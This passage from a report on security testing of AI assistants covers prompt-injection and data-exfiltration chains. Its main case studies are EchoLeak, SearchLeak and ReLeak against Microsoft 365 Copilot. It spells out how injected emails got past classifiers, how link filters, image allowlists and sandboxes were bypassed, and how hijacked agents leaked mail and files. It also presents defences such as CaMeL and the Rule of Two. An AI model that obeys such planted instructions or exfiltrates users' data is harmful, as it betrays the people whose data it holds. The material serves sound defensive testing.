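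Sinha and Chavan used fake markers, tested only one kind of numeric data, and do not claim that products in use contain a decoder like theirs. A simple rule that detects hex dumps reduced leakage from 95.6 per cent to zero. Checking whether the numbers describe a valid shape also stops this version of the attack.

The decoder is a serious obstacle for a real attacker, who would need a product that happens to turn the right numbers back into text. But an agent may do the decoding itself, as in the Manus case. Spreadsheets are a more ordinary risk for the mail assistant. The Hacker News reports that a flaw called CellShock could let an instruction hidden in untrusted data make Claude for Excel write formulas that sent out data from the user's file. A tester can look for both problems by saving the text that the filter checks and the text that reaches the model. Any content that appears only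 in the second has bypassed the filter.

### A service that several accounts share

ChatGPT runs code in a container, an isolated environment that cannot connect to other customers' containers. TechRadar's *A worrying ChatGPT bug let strangers read Gmail messages* describes a way around this isolation that Check Point Research found. All containers could reach the same internal service for installing software packages. A container could attach notes to a package there, and other accounts' containers could read them.

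The attacker leaves instructions in these notes and sends the victim a prompt or a shared conversation that makes ChatGPT read them. In Check Point's demonstration, ChatGPT fetched email from the victim's connected Gmail account and sent it to the attacker's session during one ordinary reply. OpenAI has blocked this attack path.

The attacker still has to get the first prompt to the victim, but that prompt only has to point to the notes. A filter on shared conversations might have stopped the attack, but it would have had to flag a prompt that contained neither the real instructions nor the stolen mail.

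Testing for this kind of sharing doesn't require prompt injection. The tester opens two accounts, writes a random string from one account's container to every service it can reach, and looks for the string from the other account's container. A tester with only one account can't do this, and an agreement to test "the assistant" may exclude the vendor's internal services. Customers usually have no right to probe those services either, which leaves the testing to the vendor.

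### A seller who supplies the product description

In the shopping experiment by Wang and colleagues, the attacker was a service provider, meaning the outside company whose product the agent reads about, not the company that runs the agent. The agents were proactive, making suggestions and offering further help without waiting for a request each time.

The seller's text could give the assistant up to three instructions: to promote the product, to connect it to what the assistant knew about the shopper, and to offer help with it, such as a set-up checklist. The researchers tested several combinations, using GPT-5 as both assistant and shopper. The table gives the results from one of their three environments, with 144 cases in each row.

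| Directions in the seller's text | Agent recommended the product | Shopper approved it |
|---|---|---|
| None | 43.1% | 11.8% |
| Promote | 81.3% | 43.8% |
| Promote and offer help | 97.9% | 34.0% |
| Promote and connect to the shopper | 93.1% | 79.9% |
| All three | 100% | 88.2% |

Offers of help lowered approval unless the agent also gave personal reasons, but a tester who counted only recommendations would have thought these offers made the attack stronger. The researchers replayed 43 of the proposals to see whether length explained the difference. Shoppers accepted 90.7 per cent of proposals of about 340 words that correctly matched the product to their needs, and 60.5 per cent of proposals of about 970 words that had no such match.

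Longer conversations gave a weaker result. In 25 tasks with up to five exchanges each, the number in which the user fully approved the seller's goal rose from two (8 per cent) to six (24 per cent). These goals included joining events and taking on unpaid duties. In the shopping tests, the seller's product always met the shopper's basic requirements, so the study doesn't show that a seller could push a plainly unsuitable product.

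The mail assistant's tester can't detect this attack from a single conversation. The tester has to run the same request for a hotel in Lisbon many times, half with the hotel's own text and half with a neutral description of the same facts, and compare how often the user chooses that hotel. The assistant's owner also has to decide how much influence is acceptable, since hotels have always advertised. A reasonable rule would allow text addressed to the guest but forbid text addressed to the assistant.

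### What strangers put on web pages and in email

These cases show what attackers could do in particular products. *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (Khodayari et al., 2026) measures the prompt injections that people had already put on the public web. The researchers searched about half of the October 2025 edition of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, for 3,963 phrases typical of prompt injection. They then checked the matches, partly by hand, to exclude tutorials and news articles.

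The sample contained 1.2 billion addresses on 24.8 million hosts. The researchers confirmed 12,075 injections on 9,676 pages, or about 8 pages in a million. Adding results from two search services for internet-connected machines brought the total to 15,387 injections on 11,722 pages. Some injections had more than one aim, so the counts by aim below add up to more than the total.

| Apparent aim | Injections |
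|---|---|
| Disrupt the AI system, for example by making it output random numbers | 8,894 |
| Keep AI systems from reusing personal or copyrighted content | 4,093 |
| Find out whether a visitor is an AI bot | 3,096 |
| Override the instructions for no clear purpose | 2,632 |
| Promote a product, source or job candidate | 1,521 |
| Steal data | 13 |

Most of the people who wrote these injections were defending a website against automated visitors. In the Common Crawl part of the sample, the site's own operator had written 80.6 per cent of the injections. Attempts at data theft, which dominate the security research described so far, made up less than 0.1 per cent of the total.

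The researchers also had 13 models summarise pages containing 100 of the injections. The models followed the injected instruction in 3.9 per cent of runs when the page arrived as plain text and in 1.1 per cent when it arrived as HTML. About 87 per cent of all the injections were invisible to human readers, and converting a page to plain text removes the HTML clues that a passage is hidden. Part of the difference is also due to errors in 20.3 per cent of the HTML runs, mainly because the pages were too long for some models. Testers should therefore send web pages through the product's own converter, because pasting in the visible text leaves out the hidden passages.

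Khodayari and colleagues call their count a lower bound because they could not search pages behind a login, text inside images, or pages that a site shows only to AI agents. They report that 99 per cent of the injections are meant to replace the model's task, but many of their search phrases were orders to ignore earlier instructions, so they were bound to find mostly that kind.

The study also leaves out email. *Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails* (Mascellino, 2026) summarises a report published on 7 October by the security company Barracuda, which describes a phishing email designed to trick both the recipient and the recipient's AI assistant. The recipient saw what looked like internal correspondence, with a password-protected attachment and the password in the message. Hidden text could make the assistant present the message as legitimate or urgent, so that a recipient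 who had overlooked it would open it.

The email came from a public-sector domain and had a good spam rating, which helped it get past filters that check the sender. Barracuda doesn't say how widespread the campaign was, and Mascellino mentions no case in which it succeeded against an assistant. Barracuda also describes an invoice email with a hidden instruction for the assistant to add a false priority task to change a supplier's payment details.

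### Observed attacks or possible ones

One answer is that testers should follow what attackers do. Khodayari and colleagues found that 54 templates accounted for 95 per cent of the injections, so even a tester with little time can try nearly every kind they observed in a single afternoon of testing. Studying real attacks also corrects researchers' tendency to focus on dramatic thefts. The phishing email is meant only to produce a misleading summary, which few automated tests can detect. The list of possible attacks, by contrast, is endless, because a researcher who also builds the pipeline, as Sinha and Chavan did, can always find another that works.

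The counterargument is that the record of observed attacks depends on where people look, and hardly anyone outside the companies can search private calendars, mailboxes and assistants' memories. Security researchers, not victims, reported the flaws in Gemini, Copilot, ChatGPT and Manus described above. If a vendor waits for real attacks before starting a repair, users would also be exposed until it is finished. Microsoft took about eight months to fix CoSnitch.

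The second answer is more convincing for choosing entry points. An owner can list them from the design, and there are few enough to test every one that a stranger can write to, including those nobody has attacked yet. Observed attacks are more useful for choosing the wording, which can vary without limit. The mail assistant's tester could begin with Barracuda's false urgent message, hide it in each of the ways the company lists (HTML comments, invisible text, Base64 and zero-width characters), and deliver it by email, invitation, attachment and web page. The tester can then try revised wordings through the same channels. Testing messages hidden in numbers can wait until someone finds a component that would decode them.

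## How Microsoft 365 Copilot leaked data, 2025 to 2026

Microsoft 365 Copilot, the assistant in Outlook, Word, Teams and Microsoft's other office programs, works much like the invented mail assistant. When an employee asks a question, it searches the mail, files, internal websites and chats that the employee can open, and adds the relevant passages to the context. Researchers have published several attacks that let a stranger take data from it, including EchoLeak (June 2025), SearchLeak (June 2026) and ReLeak (December 2026). Reprompt and CoSnitch concerned the consumer version of Copilot. Each attack had to get past several safeguards, and testing those safeguards one at a time could have missed it.

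### EchoLeak: an email and a Teams service

The researchers of Aim Labs, then part of the company Aim Security, took about three months to reverse engineer Copilot, according to Fortune (2025). They reported their attack to Microsoft in January 2025. Ravia (2025), in *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability*, describes how it worked:

1. The attacker sends an employee an email from any address. Microsoft runs a classifier to keep injections away from the model, but this email reads like instructions to the person receiving it and never mentions an AI, so the classifier lets it through.
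2. The employee later asks Copilot a work question, and Copilot's search retrieves the email along with internal documents.
3. The model follows the email. It picks the most sensitive item in the context and writes it into a web address.
4. Copilot's software removes links to outside sites from replies, but it recognises only the usual notation for a link. The attacker's email asks for a rarer notation that puts the address on a separate line, and the link stays in.
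5. The same notation also works for images, which the browser fetches without a click. The page's Content Security Policy allows images only from a list of domains. The attacker's server isn't on it, but a Teams service that fetches any address passed to it is. The browser contacts Teams, Teams contacts the attacker's server, and the stolen text arrives as part of the address.

Copilot normally names the documents it used for an answer, which might have made the employee suspicious. The email prevented this with an instruction to its "recipient" never to refer to it, for compliance reasons.

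Researchers call such an attack zero-click because the victim doesn't have to open the email or click on anything. The victim does have to use Copilot, and Copilot's search has to find the email. Aim Labs therefore wrote one long email with sections on common office topics, such as staff onboarding and leave, and repeated the instructions in each. Such search systems often turn each passage into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, then retrieve the passages whose numbers are closest to the question's. If the software splits a long email into passages, each passage is another chance for the email to match a question.

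Aim Labs had also considered changing random characters in copies of the same text. With one OpenAI embedding model, the similarity between a text and its altered copy fell as low as 0.7, less than the similarity between phrases about greeting cards and the philosophy of science. A language model could presumably still read all the copies. Aim Labs didn't know which model Copilot's search used, so it relied on the plain headings, which were enough. A tester who sends one short email on one topic might record a pass only because the search never returned the email.

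EchoLeak had several ways to get data out, because the researchers looked for another route whenever a safeguard or an inconvenience got in the way. In the first version, the employee had to click the link. In the second, a SharePoint service fetched the image, but only if the employee had accepted an invitation to the attacker's site. The Teams version required neither a click nor an accepted invitation.

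Microsoft finished fixing the flaw in May 2025, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft 365 Copilot*, and published its advisory on 11 June. It scored 9.3 out of 10 on CVSS, the usual severity scale, and The Hacker News (2025) reported no evidence of malicious use. Zenity Labs pointed out that researchers had known about the techniques for one to two years. Willison credited Microsoft with filtering links at all, but noted that it had forgotten the second notation.

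*EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) mentions two changes that followed. Copilot reportedly strips the rarer kind of link and embedded images from incoming outside content, and customers can stop it from using outside messages in some situations. The second change makes Copilot less useful, since much of an employee's work arrives from outside. Reddy and Gujral think that tagging outside text and telling the model to distrust it could have stopped the attack. That seems optimistic, since adaptive attacks have beaten Spotlighting, a defence of this type.

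### SearchLeak: a link and a reply that arrives in pieces

A year later, the attack started with a link to Microsoft's own website. Copilot Enterprise Search treated a query in the web address as a prompt, so the employee only had to click the link, according to the Varonis account republished by the Cloud Security Alliance. Phishing-link detectors were unlikely to flag the link because it led to a genuine microsoft.com address, as The Next Web notes.

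The prompt told Copilot to search the employee's mail and put what it found into the address of an image. Microsoft had a safeguard against this too. Its software wraps Copilot's reply in a marker that makes the browser show any code as harmless text. SoylentNews' *SearchLeak exploit shows why the industry's approach to LLM security fails* explains that the browser displayed the reply piece by piece as the model produced it, but the software added the marker only at the end. The browser therefore treated the unfinished reply as part of the page and requested the image before the marker arrived.

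The last obstacle was the Content Security Policy, which kept the browser from contacting the attacker's server. But the policy allowed Bing, whose "Search by Image" function fetches pictures from addresses that a user supplies. According to SC Media's *SearchLeak vulnerability allows data theft from Microsoft 365 Copilot Enterprise*, the attack sent the address to this function, and Bing passed the stolen text to the attacker's server.

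Varonis, quoted in ThreatCluster's *SearchLeak attack turns Copilot Enterprise into an insider threat*, says each step was necessary. Without the prompt in the link, the attacker couldn't have put an image in the reply. Without the delay in the marker, the browser would have shown the image code as text. Without Bing, the policy would have blocked the request. Microsoft could therefore have stopped this chain by fixing any one of the three, but an attacker could then have combined the other two with something new.

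Microsoft assigned SearchLeak the number CVE-2026-42824 on 4 June 2026 and had fixed it by the time Varonis published its findings on 15 June. The Hacker News' *One-Click Microsoft 365 Copilot Flaw Could Have Let Attackers Steal Emails* (2026) reports that Microsoft rated the flaw critical but gave it a CVSS score of 6.5, while the US National Vulnerability Database gave it 7.5. A security team that prioritises by score would have put SearchLeak well below EchoLeak, although SearchLeak could expose the one-time codes that protect other accounts. ThaiCERT's *Microsoft 365 Copilot Vulnerability Could Allow Data Theft Through a Link Click* (2026) mentions no reports of active exploitation.

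### ReLeak: one email and three ways out

The team that discovered EchoLeak joined Cato Networks when it bought Aim Security in September 2025. On 3 December 2026, the team published *ReLeak* (Simonovich, 2026), which describes three more zero-click attack chains. According to Infosecurity Magazine, the researchers this time used AI agents to generate hostile prompts and test them on Copilot.

The attack again began with an email that Microsoft's injection filter failed to stop. Fadilpašić (2026) reports in *Hackers build zero-click attacks in Microsoft Copilot* that Copilot refused a direct instruction but followed one presented as a business requirement. The January 2025 attack used a similar trick, with an email that addressed the employee instead of the assistant.

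The first chain put confidential text into the address of an image, and Bing fetched the address. Infosecurity Magazine and Punto Informatico both name Bing, but Fadilpašić names Teams, the service used in EchoLeak.

In the second chain, Copilot created a file in OneDrive or SharePoint containing a link with the stolen text in it. Microsoft's background processing then opened the link, which sent the text to the attacker. The researchers got this to work with Word, Excel, PowerPoint and PDF files. The employee never had to open the file, and the link could be opened after the chat had ended. Pravda.ru's *Ваш рабочий ИИ молча пересылает секреты*, a weaker source, puts the delay at one to eight minutes.

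The third chain used the sandbox, the isolated environment where Copilot runs short programs. According to Punto Informatico, Microsoft's documentation said that the sandbox blocks outgoing network traffic. The researchers found ways around the restriction, and a Python program sent the data directly to their server. Unlike the other routes, this one did not need a Microsoft service to fetch an image or link.

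Cato reported the flaws between 29 July and 20 August 2026. Microsoft fixed the sandbox flaw on 17 September, the file chain on 11 November and the image chain on 15 November. The sandbox fix took between four and just over seven weeks, and the other two took roughly 12 to 16 weeks. Only the sandbox flaw had a public entry in the vulnerability databases when the report appeared, with a score of 8.6.

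*Breaking the M365 Copilot Sandbox with ChatMate* (Lahav, 2026) describes an earlier escape from the sandbox that year, which began when an employee asked Copilot about a malicious document. The document led Copilot to break out of the sandbox and open a two-way channel that let the attacker type prompts into the employee's session and read the answers. HeadTopics' *RubrikがMicrosoft 365 Copilotの脆弱性と攻撃手法ChatMateを公開、リモートプロンプト実行によりサンドボックスから脱出* explains that the sandbox itself could not reach the internet, but the machine underneath it could, and a flaw in Azure's software let the program reach that machine. The researchers reported this in February 2026 and Microsoft fixed it in April, so Cato found another way out within about four months of the fix.

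PromptArmor's *Copilot Cowork Sandbox Bypass Gives Attackers Remote Control* describes a similar problem in a related product. A malicious Skill (an add-on for the agent) read commands from an attacker's server and could send back mail, files and chat history.

### The chains compared

| Attack | Entry point | Last safeguard before the exit | How the data got out | Reported | Fixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
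| EchoLeak | Email | List of allowed image sources | A Teams service on the list fetched the attacker's address | January 2025 | May 2025 |
| SearchLeak | Link to microsoft.com | List of allowed image sources | Bing, also on the list, fetched the attacker's address | Before 4 June 2026 | By 15 June 2026 |
| ReLeak, image | Email | Restrictions on requests to outside servers | Bing fetched the attacker's address | 29 July to 20 August 2026 | 15 November 2026 |
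| ReLeak, file | Email | Restrictions on requests to outside servers | Background processing opened a link in a saved file | 29 July to 20 August 2026 | 11 November 2026 |
| ReLeak, code | Email | Network block on the sandbox | A program got round the block | 29 July to 20 August 2026 | 17 September 2026 |

In four of the five chains, a Microsoft service contacted the attacker's server on Copilot's behalf. Such services have good reasons to open addresses, since an image search has to fetch images. But they make a list of trusted domains much less effective, because the list restricts which servers the browser may contact and doesn't control where the data may end up.

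Ravia's account of EchoLeak lists about 30 entries for allowed image sources, including Bing. Several entries cover every server under a domain, so the real list is longer. In June 2025, an outside tester could have checked whether each service on it would fetch an address chosen by a stranger. That check would have covered the route SearchLeak took a year later. ReLeak suggests that after one function of a service is repaired, the others still need to be checked. It doesn't prove that Microsoft's repair of SearchLeak was faulty, because SearchLeak and ReLeak may have used different functions of Bing.

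The injection filter failed in EchoLeak and in all of ReLeak. But in SearchLeak, the instructions came from the web address and reached Copilot as the employee's own query, so a filter for retrieved mail would not have checked them.

The file chain leaves a new kind of evidence. In the EchoLeak and SearchLeak attacks, the reply on the screen triggered the request, so a tester watching the browser's traffic could have seen it. In the file chain, Microsoft's own machines send the request after the conversation, so it would not appear in the browser's traffic. The code chain also bypasses the browser, along with every safeguard for links and images. According to Cato's researchers, the old weakness "gains more ways out" as Copilot gains more ways to act.

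### How a safeguard can pass its own test

Nobody outside Microsoft knows exactly which tests these safeguards had passed. But for each one, it is easy to design a sensible test that it would pass even though the full attack chain still worked.

A test of the injection filter would use a collection of known injections, most of them addressed to an AI. The filter could catch nearly all of them and still miss an email that asks a colleague to compile some information. Ravia says that good collections of real injections are scarce and that the email could easily pass for instructions to a person. A stricter filter would help only to a point, because employees send each other such requests, and blocking them all would make Copilot useless for ordinary mail.

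A tester would check the link filter by putting an outside link into a reply and confirming that it disappears. The filter passes this test if the link uses the usual notation. To find the gap, the tester has to work from a list of every notation the display accepts as a link, which is longer than the list in the filter's specification. This is the kind of fault cirosec looks for by reading the display component's code.

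SearchLeak acted before the marker took effect, but the marker would still pass any test that examines the finished reply. Automated tests would normally miss this flaw because they wait for the model to finish before scoring the text. Detecting it requires a test that runs in a real browser, with a server that records when each request arrives.

A test of the list of allowed image sources passes if the browser refuses to load a picture from an unknown server, and the browser did refuse. The flaw was in Teams or Bing, whose testers may have no reason to consider an assistant that writes confidential text into addresses. A service that fetches public pictures is fairly harmless until a program that can read a mailbox can also choose the address.

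A tester can check the sandbox by running a program that tries to open an ordinary outside connection. If the attempt fails, the result matches the documentation. The sandbox in the ChatMate case would have passed this test because it had no connection of its own. To find the flaw, the tester would have had to attack the software beneath the sandbox.

Several layers of safeguards can give less protection than their separate test results suggest. If three safeguards each stop 90 per cent of test attacks, and their failures are independent and random, only one attack in 1,000 will pass all three. But most of the gaps in Copilot's safeguards were not random. A filter that misses a particular link notation misses it every time, so an attacker who has found one such gap in each layer can get through all of them whenever the model follows the attacker's instructions.

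Safeguards along one route reinforce each other because an attacker has to beat them all, but when data can leave by several exits, the attacker needs only one that is open. If an owner is 90 per cent sure that each of five exits is closed, and the doubts are independent, the chance that all five are closed is 0.9⁵, or 59 per cent. After Microsoft fixed the sandbox in September, the file chain stayed open for almost eight more weeks, and an attacker who knew both could have switched to it. The ReLeak researchers said the three chains could also be combined in a larger attack, though they didn't demonstrate that.

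To test the mail assistant for such chains, a tester would send the planted email from an outside account, wait until the assistant's search can find it, and ask ordinary questions in the real application. The tester should write each email to request the data in a different form: a link, an image, a saved file of each type, or a program. The tester's server has to record requests while the reply is appearing and for at least an hour after the chat ends, given the delays reported for ReLeak.

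The weakness of such a test is that it stops at the first safeguard that holds. If the injection filter blocks the email, the tester learns nothing about the exits through which data could leave. A team with ten days could spend nine of them rewording the email to get past the filter. AI agents, which Cato used, are one way to shorten that work because they can try wordings and exits far faster than a person. It is harder to say how much time they saved, because the team had spent three months on Copilot before EchoLeak, largely learning how the product works, and already had that knowledge when it started on ReLeak.

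### Microsoft's defences and its side of the case

According to the researchers, Microsoft added several defences around the model in Copilot: a filter on its input, removal or neutralisation of links and code in its output, a restriction on where the browser may load images from, and a sandbox without network access. SoylentNews adds that Copilot could not submit web forms or send mail in response to an injection. The mail assistant can send mail, so an attacker could get data out more easily there and would not need most of the steps above.

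Microsoft also tests for this kind of attack. Its AI red team has used PyRIT on Copilot products, and its XPIA test can plant attacks in an inbox, the entry point for EchoLeak and ReLeak. Such a test might have found them, depending on how the planted emails were worded and which outbound data channels the testers monitored.

Microsoft has said little publicly about the flaws. Its advisory on EchoLeak describes the flaw as "AI command injection" that lets an unauthorised attacker disclose information. Microsoft fixed the flaws on its own servers, so customers had nothing to install, and published details or allowed others to publish them only afterwards. It paid the finders of ChatMate $48,000, according to HeadTopics. The incidents also provide some support for layered defence. Copilot refused the blunt instructions, and Aim Labs had to find four bypasses to get a zero-click attack, after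 earlier versions of the attack failed at one layer or another.

Cato's researchers judge that "too little progress has been made" since EchoLeak. Cato sells protection for AI systems, so it has an interest in that conclusion, but the evidence on how attacks get in supports it. An email that reads like ordinary business still got through about a year and a half after Microsoft first heard of the method. The evidence on how data gets out is more mixed. Two of the three ReLeak chains used new routes, which may mean that the old ones had become harder to use, or only that new functions offered easier ones.

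The published leaks do not show how many flaws Microsoft's own testers caught before release, or that Copilot is less safe than its competitors. Copilot is widely used and handles valuable data, Microsoft pays for reports, and one team came back to it after learning how it works, all of which make published findings more likely. Researchers have found comparable leaks in Gemini and ChatGPT, and a product with no published leaks may have had less attention. A fair comparison would need the same testers to spend the same time on each product.

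No one has reported a customer who lost data through EchoLeak, SearchLeak or ReLeak, but the assurance is stronger for EchoLeak than for ReLeak. For EchoLeak, Ravia says Microsoft confirmed that no customers were affected, and Microsoft can at least search its own services' records for suspicious requests. For ReLeak, Infosecurity Magazine reports only that Cato was not aware of any affected customers. Cato can't see other companies' traffic, and victims would have had little to notice, since the email could stay unopened and the data could leave through Microsoft's own services.

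## Testing the software on the assumption that the model is hijacked

In an assumed-hijack test, testers replace the model's output with the tool calls and text an attacker would want, then check what the surrounding software allows. They can do this without first getting a malicious email past the product's injection filter. The test applies David C's advice to design as if an attacker had direct access to the model's tools.

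### How to run the test

1. In a test copy of the mail assistant, the tester replaces the model with a small program that returns prepared output. The permissions, filters, confirmation screens, network rules and reply display stay as customers have them.
2. The tester logs in as an ordinary user and makes an ordinary request, such as the one about Lisbon, because some rules depend on what the user asked for.
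3. The prepared output fetches a file with a planted secret and tries to send the secret out through one exit, for example in an email to a stranger.
4. The tester checks the stranger's mailbox, the outside server and the tool log, and records whether the software carried out the call, refused it or asked the user.
5. The tester repeats this for every other exit, and for harmful actions that move no data, such as deleting messages.

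A fixed rule gives the same answer every time, so one attempt per call is usually enough. The result also stays valid when the vendor replaces the model, as long as the software around the model doesn't change. A check that is itself a model has to be tested with repeated and reworded attempts, like any other model.

The tester should also check whether anyone noticed the refused calls. David C recommends logging tool calls and responding to failed ones, because an attacker will probably have to refine the attack and may cause failures early on.

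The test shows what a hijacked model could do, but not how easily an attacker could hijack it. Customers of a hosted assistant can't replace its model to run the test themselves, but they can ask the vendor for the results or use the assistant's credentials to send requests to their own connected systems. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) warns that a valid credential doesn't establish which actions are authorised. If a customer database accepts every request that carries the assistant's credential, a hijacked model can read every record.

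### The mail assistant, tool by tool

| Part of the assistant | Private data it reaches | Exit path it opens |
|---|---|---|
| Mailbox | The user's mail and attachments | Mail to any address |
| File search | Contracts and other files | None |
| Calendar | Appointments | Replies to organisers, and events that others can read |
| Web pages | None | The requested address can contain data |
| Reply display | None of its own | The address of an image can contain data |
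| Short programs | Only what the model passes to them | Network connections, if the sandbox allows any |
| Memory | Notes from earlier sessions | None directly, but a note can carry data into a later session |

Four parts hold private data and five provide a way to send data out, so 20 combinations could leak something. The tester tries all 20 because the software may block some of them, for instance by never passing files to programs. If none is blocked, the owner can compare possible restrictions by how many combinations each would remove.

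| Single restriction | Combinations removed | What the user loses |
|---|---|---|
| Hold outgoing mail for approval | 4 | Unattended replies |
| Remove file search | 5 | Answers based on files |
| Block requests to outside addresses from pages, images and programs | 12 | Linked web pages and remote images |
| Reduce the assistant's rights to the sender's once it has read a stranger's text | 20 | Nearly everything except a summary |

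The last restriction follows a principle David C takes from an online discussion between Willison and Baibhav Bista, that when a model processes someone's text, its privileges drop to that person's. A stranger who can only send mail has no right to search the user's files or write in the user's name. Under this rule, the assistant could no longer answer anyone after reading the stranger's message about Lisbon, so the user's request would fail.

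Blocking outside requests therefore removes the most combinations while still allowing most of the Lisbon request. The remaining eight combinations use mail and calendar replies, and a second rule could cover them by limiting recipients to people the user has named or approved. But the count gives every exit equal weight, and a single email can carry a whole contract, so an owner might reasonably close that exit first. Neither rule prevents a hijacked model from deleting messages or storing a false note.

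### Network rules with gaps

A rule can look complete on paper and still leave an exit open. Willison has collected cases from commercial products.

| Product, and when Willison reported the case | The rule | The gap |
|---|---|---|
| Salesforce Agentforce, September 2025 | Images load only from listed domains | One listed domain had expired, and researchers registered it |
| Google Antigravity, November 2025 | The browser tool opens only listed domains | The default list included a public service that logs requests for anyone |
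| Claude Cowork, January 2026 | Traffic goes only to listed domains | Anthropic's own interface was listed, so the agent could upload files to an attacker's account there |
| Microsoft Copilot Cowork, May 2026 | Mail to the user's own inbox needs no approval | The mail could load outside images, which leaked links to the user's files |
| Claude chat, July 2026 | The agent opens only addresses from the user or its search tool | It also followed links in pages it had opened, so a site could offer one link per letter |

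An assumed-hijack test could have found all five without any injection. The tester checks whether a stranger could read what arrives at each permitted destination. Lists of domains don't show this, as was also clear from the Microsoft services that fetched attackers' addresses for Copilot.

The tester should also try to reach the same data through every tool. By default, Antigravity blocked the model from opening files that a project had marked as excluded, but the model identified a shell command that could print them.

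### The lethal trifecta and the Rule of Two

One short form of the test needs only a description of the product. In *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, Willison (2025) names three capabilities that together let an attacker steal data: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to communicate externally. The mail assistant has all three. Removing any one of them prevents the theft, and Willison considers external communication generally the easiest to remove.

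Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) extends the idea to harmful actions. Until models can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection, an agent should have no more than two of these properties in one session:

- A: it can process untrustworthy inputs
- B: it can access sensitive systems or private data
- C: it can change state or communicate externally

An agent that needs all three should work under supervision, such as human approval. Meta applies the rule to a hypothetical Email-Bot that closely resembles the mail assistant. The bot can drop A by reading mail only from trusted senders, or drop B by working in a test environment with no sensitive data. It can also restrict C by sending mail only to trusted recipients or after a person has checked the draft. Restricting C suits the mail assistant best, since much of its job is reading mail from strangers.

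In *New prompt injection papers*, Willison (2025) welcomed the rule because the trifecta covers only data theft. But he objected that Meta's diagram marks the combination of A and C as safe, even though an agent can do harm without any private data. For example, a mail assistant with no access to old mail or files could still send an attacker's message from the user's account.

Meta's rule applies within one session, and it allows an agent to change from one pair of properties to another if the change breaks the chain of attack. The mail assistant's memory could reconnect that chain, because a note saved while the assistant was reading a stranger's page may come back in a session that is supposed to contain only trusted text. Testers should therefore treat memory as untrusted input unless the software records where each note came from.

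The short forms take minutes, and designers can use them before any code exists. But they depend on someone knowing which tools can send data out. According to Willison, the search tool in Notion's agent could do this because it also accepted complete web addresses. Someone working from a list of tool names could easily have missed that.

### When the software asks the user

Many products ask the user to approve or reject risky calls, so a test that assumes the model is hijacked often ends at a confirmation screen. The tester shouldn't record this as a blocked attack.

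Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports an experiment with 1,053 paid testers of its coding agent. Partway through a session, the researchers replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6 per cent) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17 per cent early in a session and about 5 per cent after 50 or more prompts. An automated classifier blocked 89 per cent of the same commands. Anthropic was arguing for the classifier, and the testers may have been less careful with someone else's test project than they would be at work, so the true gap between people and the classifier could be smaller. But people also approved 97 per cent of permission prompts in actual use.

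The same users rejected 39 per cent of the plans the agent presented for approval. This suggests that people look harder at a few substantial decisions than at many small ones. The mail assistant could show all its pending replies on one screen.

A hijacked model may also write the text on the confirmation screen. If the model describes its own action, the user may approve "reply to Marta" while the tool call sends a contract to somebody else. The tester therefore has to compare the confirmation text with the call, and the software should show the recipient and attachments taken directly from the call.

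### Rules outside the model

Some defences go further and base each decision on where the data came from or what the task needs. Developers call them out-of-band defences because ordinary code, outside the model's stream of text, enforces the rule. The best known is CaMeL, which researchers at Google and ETH Zurich published in 2025. Going by the description in *CaMeLoT* (2026), it would handle the Lisbon request like this:

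1. A planning model reads only the user's request. It writes a short program in a restricted form of Python: find the messages about Lisbon, extract who is waiting for a reply, and answer them.
2. A second model reads the messages and extracts the values that the program needs. It can't call tools or instruct the planning model.
3. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program. It labels every value with its source and with the people who may read it.
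4. Before each tool call, a policy receives the call, its arguments and their labels, and returns "allow" or "deny".

The attacker's paragraph about contracts reaches only the second model, so it can't add a step that fetches contracts, but it can still make that model return a false value. Suppose the user asks the assistant to send Marta a contract, and the attacker's message gives a false address for her. The address is labeled as coming from a message, so the policy can stop the call. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) contrasts this with a plain permission to send mail, under which a hijacked agent can still hide data in a plausible email.

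FIDES labels data by trustworthiness and confidentiality. Progent sets rules for which tools an agent may call and with which arguments. The comparison below draws on Narisetty's study.

| Defence | What it labels or lists | Where it checks | What it guarantees if the labels and rules are right | Known weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CaMeL | The source and permitted readers of each value | In the interpreter, at each tool call | Untrusted text adds no steps to the plan, and data goes only where the policy allows | Some data can leak through side channels, such as errors that an attacker triggers |
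| FIDES | The trustworthiness and confidentiality of data | In the planner, before data reaches a sensitive tool | The tool receives only data with suitable labels | In the deployed form, data with a forgotten label counts as trusted |
| Progent | Permitted tools and arguments | At each tool call | The agent makes no call outside the current policy | It doesn't track where arguments came from, and a language model writes the policy |

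All three depend on someone assigning the right level of trust at the start, and they usually trust whatever the user enters. The Reprompt link would break that assumption because it filled in the user's prompt. In CaMeL, such a link would send the attacker's words straight to the planning model.

When testing these defences on the assumption that a model is hijacked, the tester has to state which model the attacker controls. In CaMeL, the tester replaces the output of the model that reads messages. Replacing the planner's output instead tests what happens if the attacker's text arrives as if the user had written it. In Progent, the tester first replaces the agent's output and then, in a separate test, replaces the policy written by the other model.

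CaMeL also has practical drawbacks. According to Narisetty, it solved 77 per cent of AgentDojo's tasks under attack, compared with 84 per cent for the undefended agent, and used nearly three times as many tokens. Developers have to rebuild their agent around it, while Progent can sit between an existing agent and its tools. Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *ClawGuard*, add that CaMeL doesn't suit open-ended agents, which decide on their tool calls as they go. ClawGuard derives rules from the user's request before the agent reads any outside content, and asks the user to confirm them. In their tests on fixed sets of attacks, it stopped every attack in AgentDojo but let through about 13 per cent in a set that hides instructions in add-ons.

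### An adaptive attack on Progent

In a June 2026 study, Narisetty objects that developers have validated out-of-band defences on fixed test sets, the same method that made model-level defences look strong until adaptive attacks broke them. The abstract applies this objection to every such defence, but the body of the paper qualifies it. Progent's developers had already tried adaptive attacks on the model that writes its policy, which succeeded roughly 0.5 to 4.2 per cent of the time, and a newer benchmark, AgentDyn, had retested Progent and CaMeL on harder tasks.

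The researchers then attacked Progent themselves. They used Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, both to run the agent and to write Progent's policies. They tested the first eight user tasks and all of the attacker's goals in each of three AgentDojo environments: the bank, the Slack workspace and the office. Progent's policy model can widen the agent's permissions after reading a tool's result, so the adaptive attack presented the harmful action as a necessary step that somebody had already authorised. They ran everything three times.

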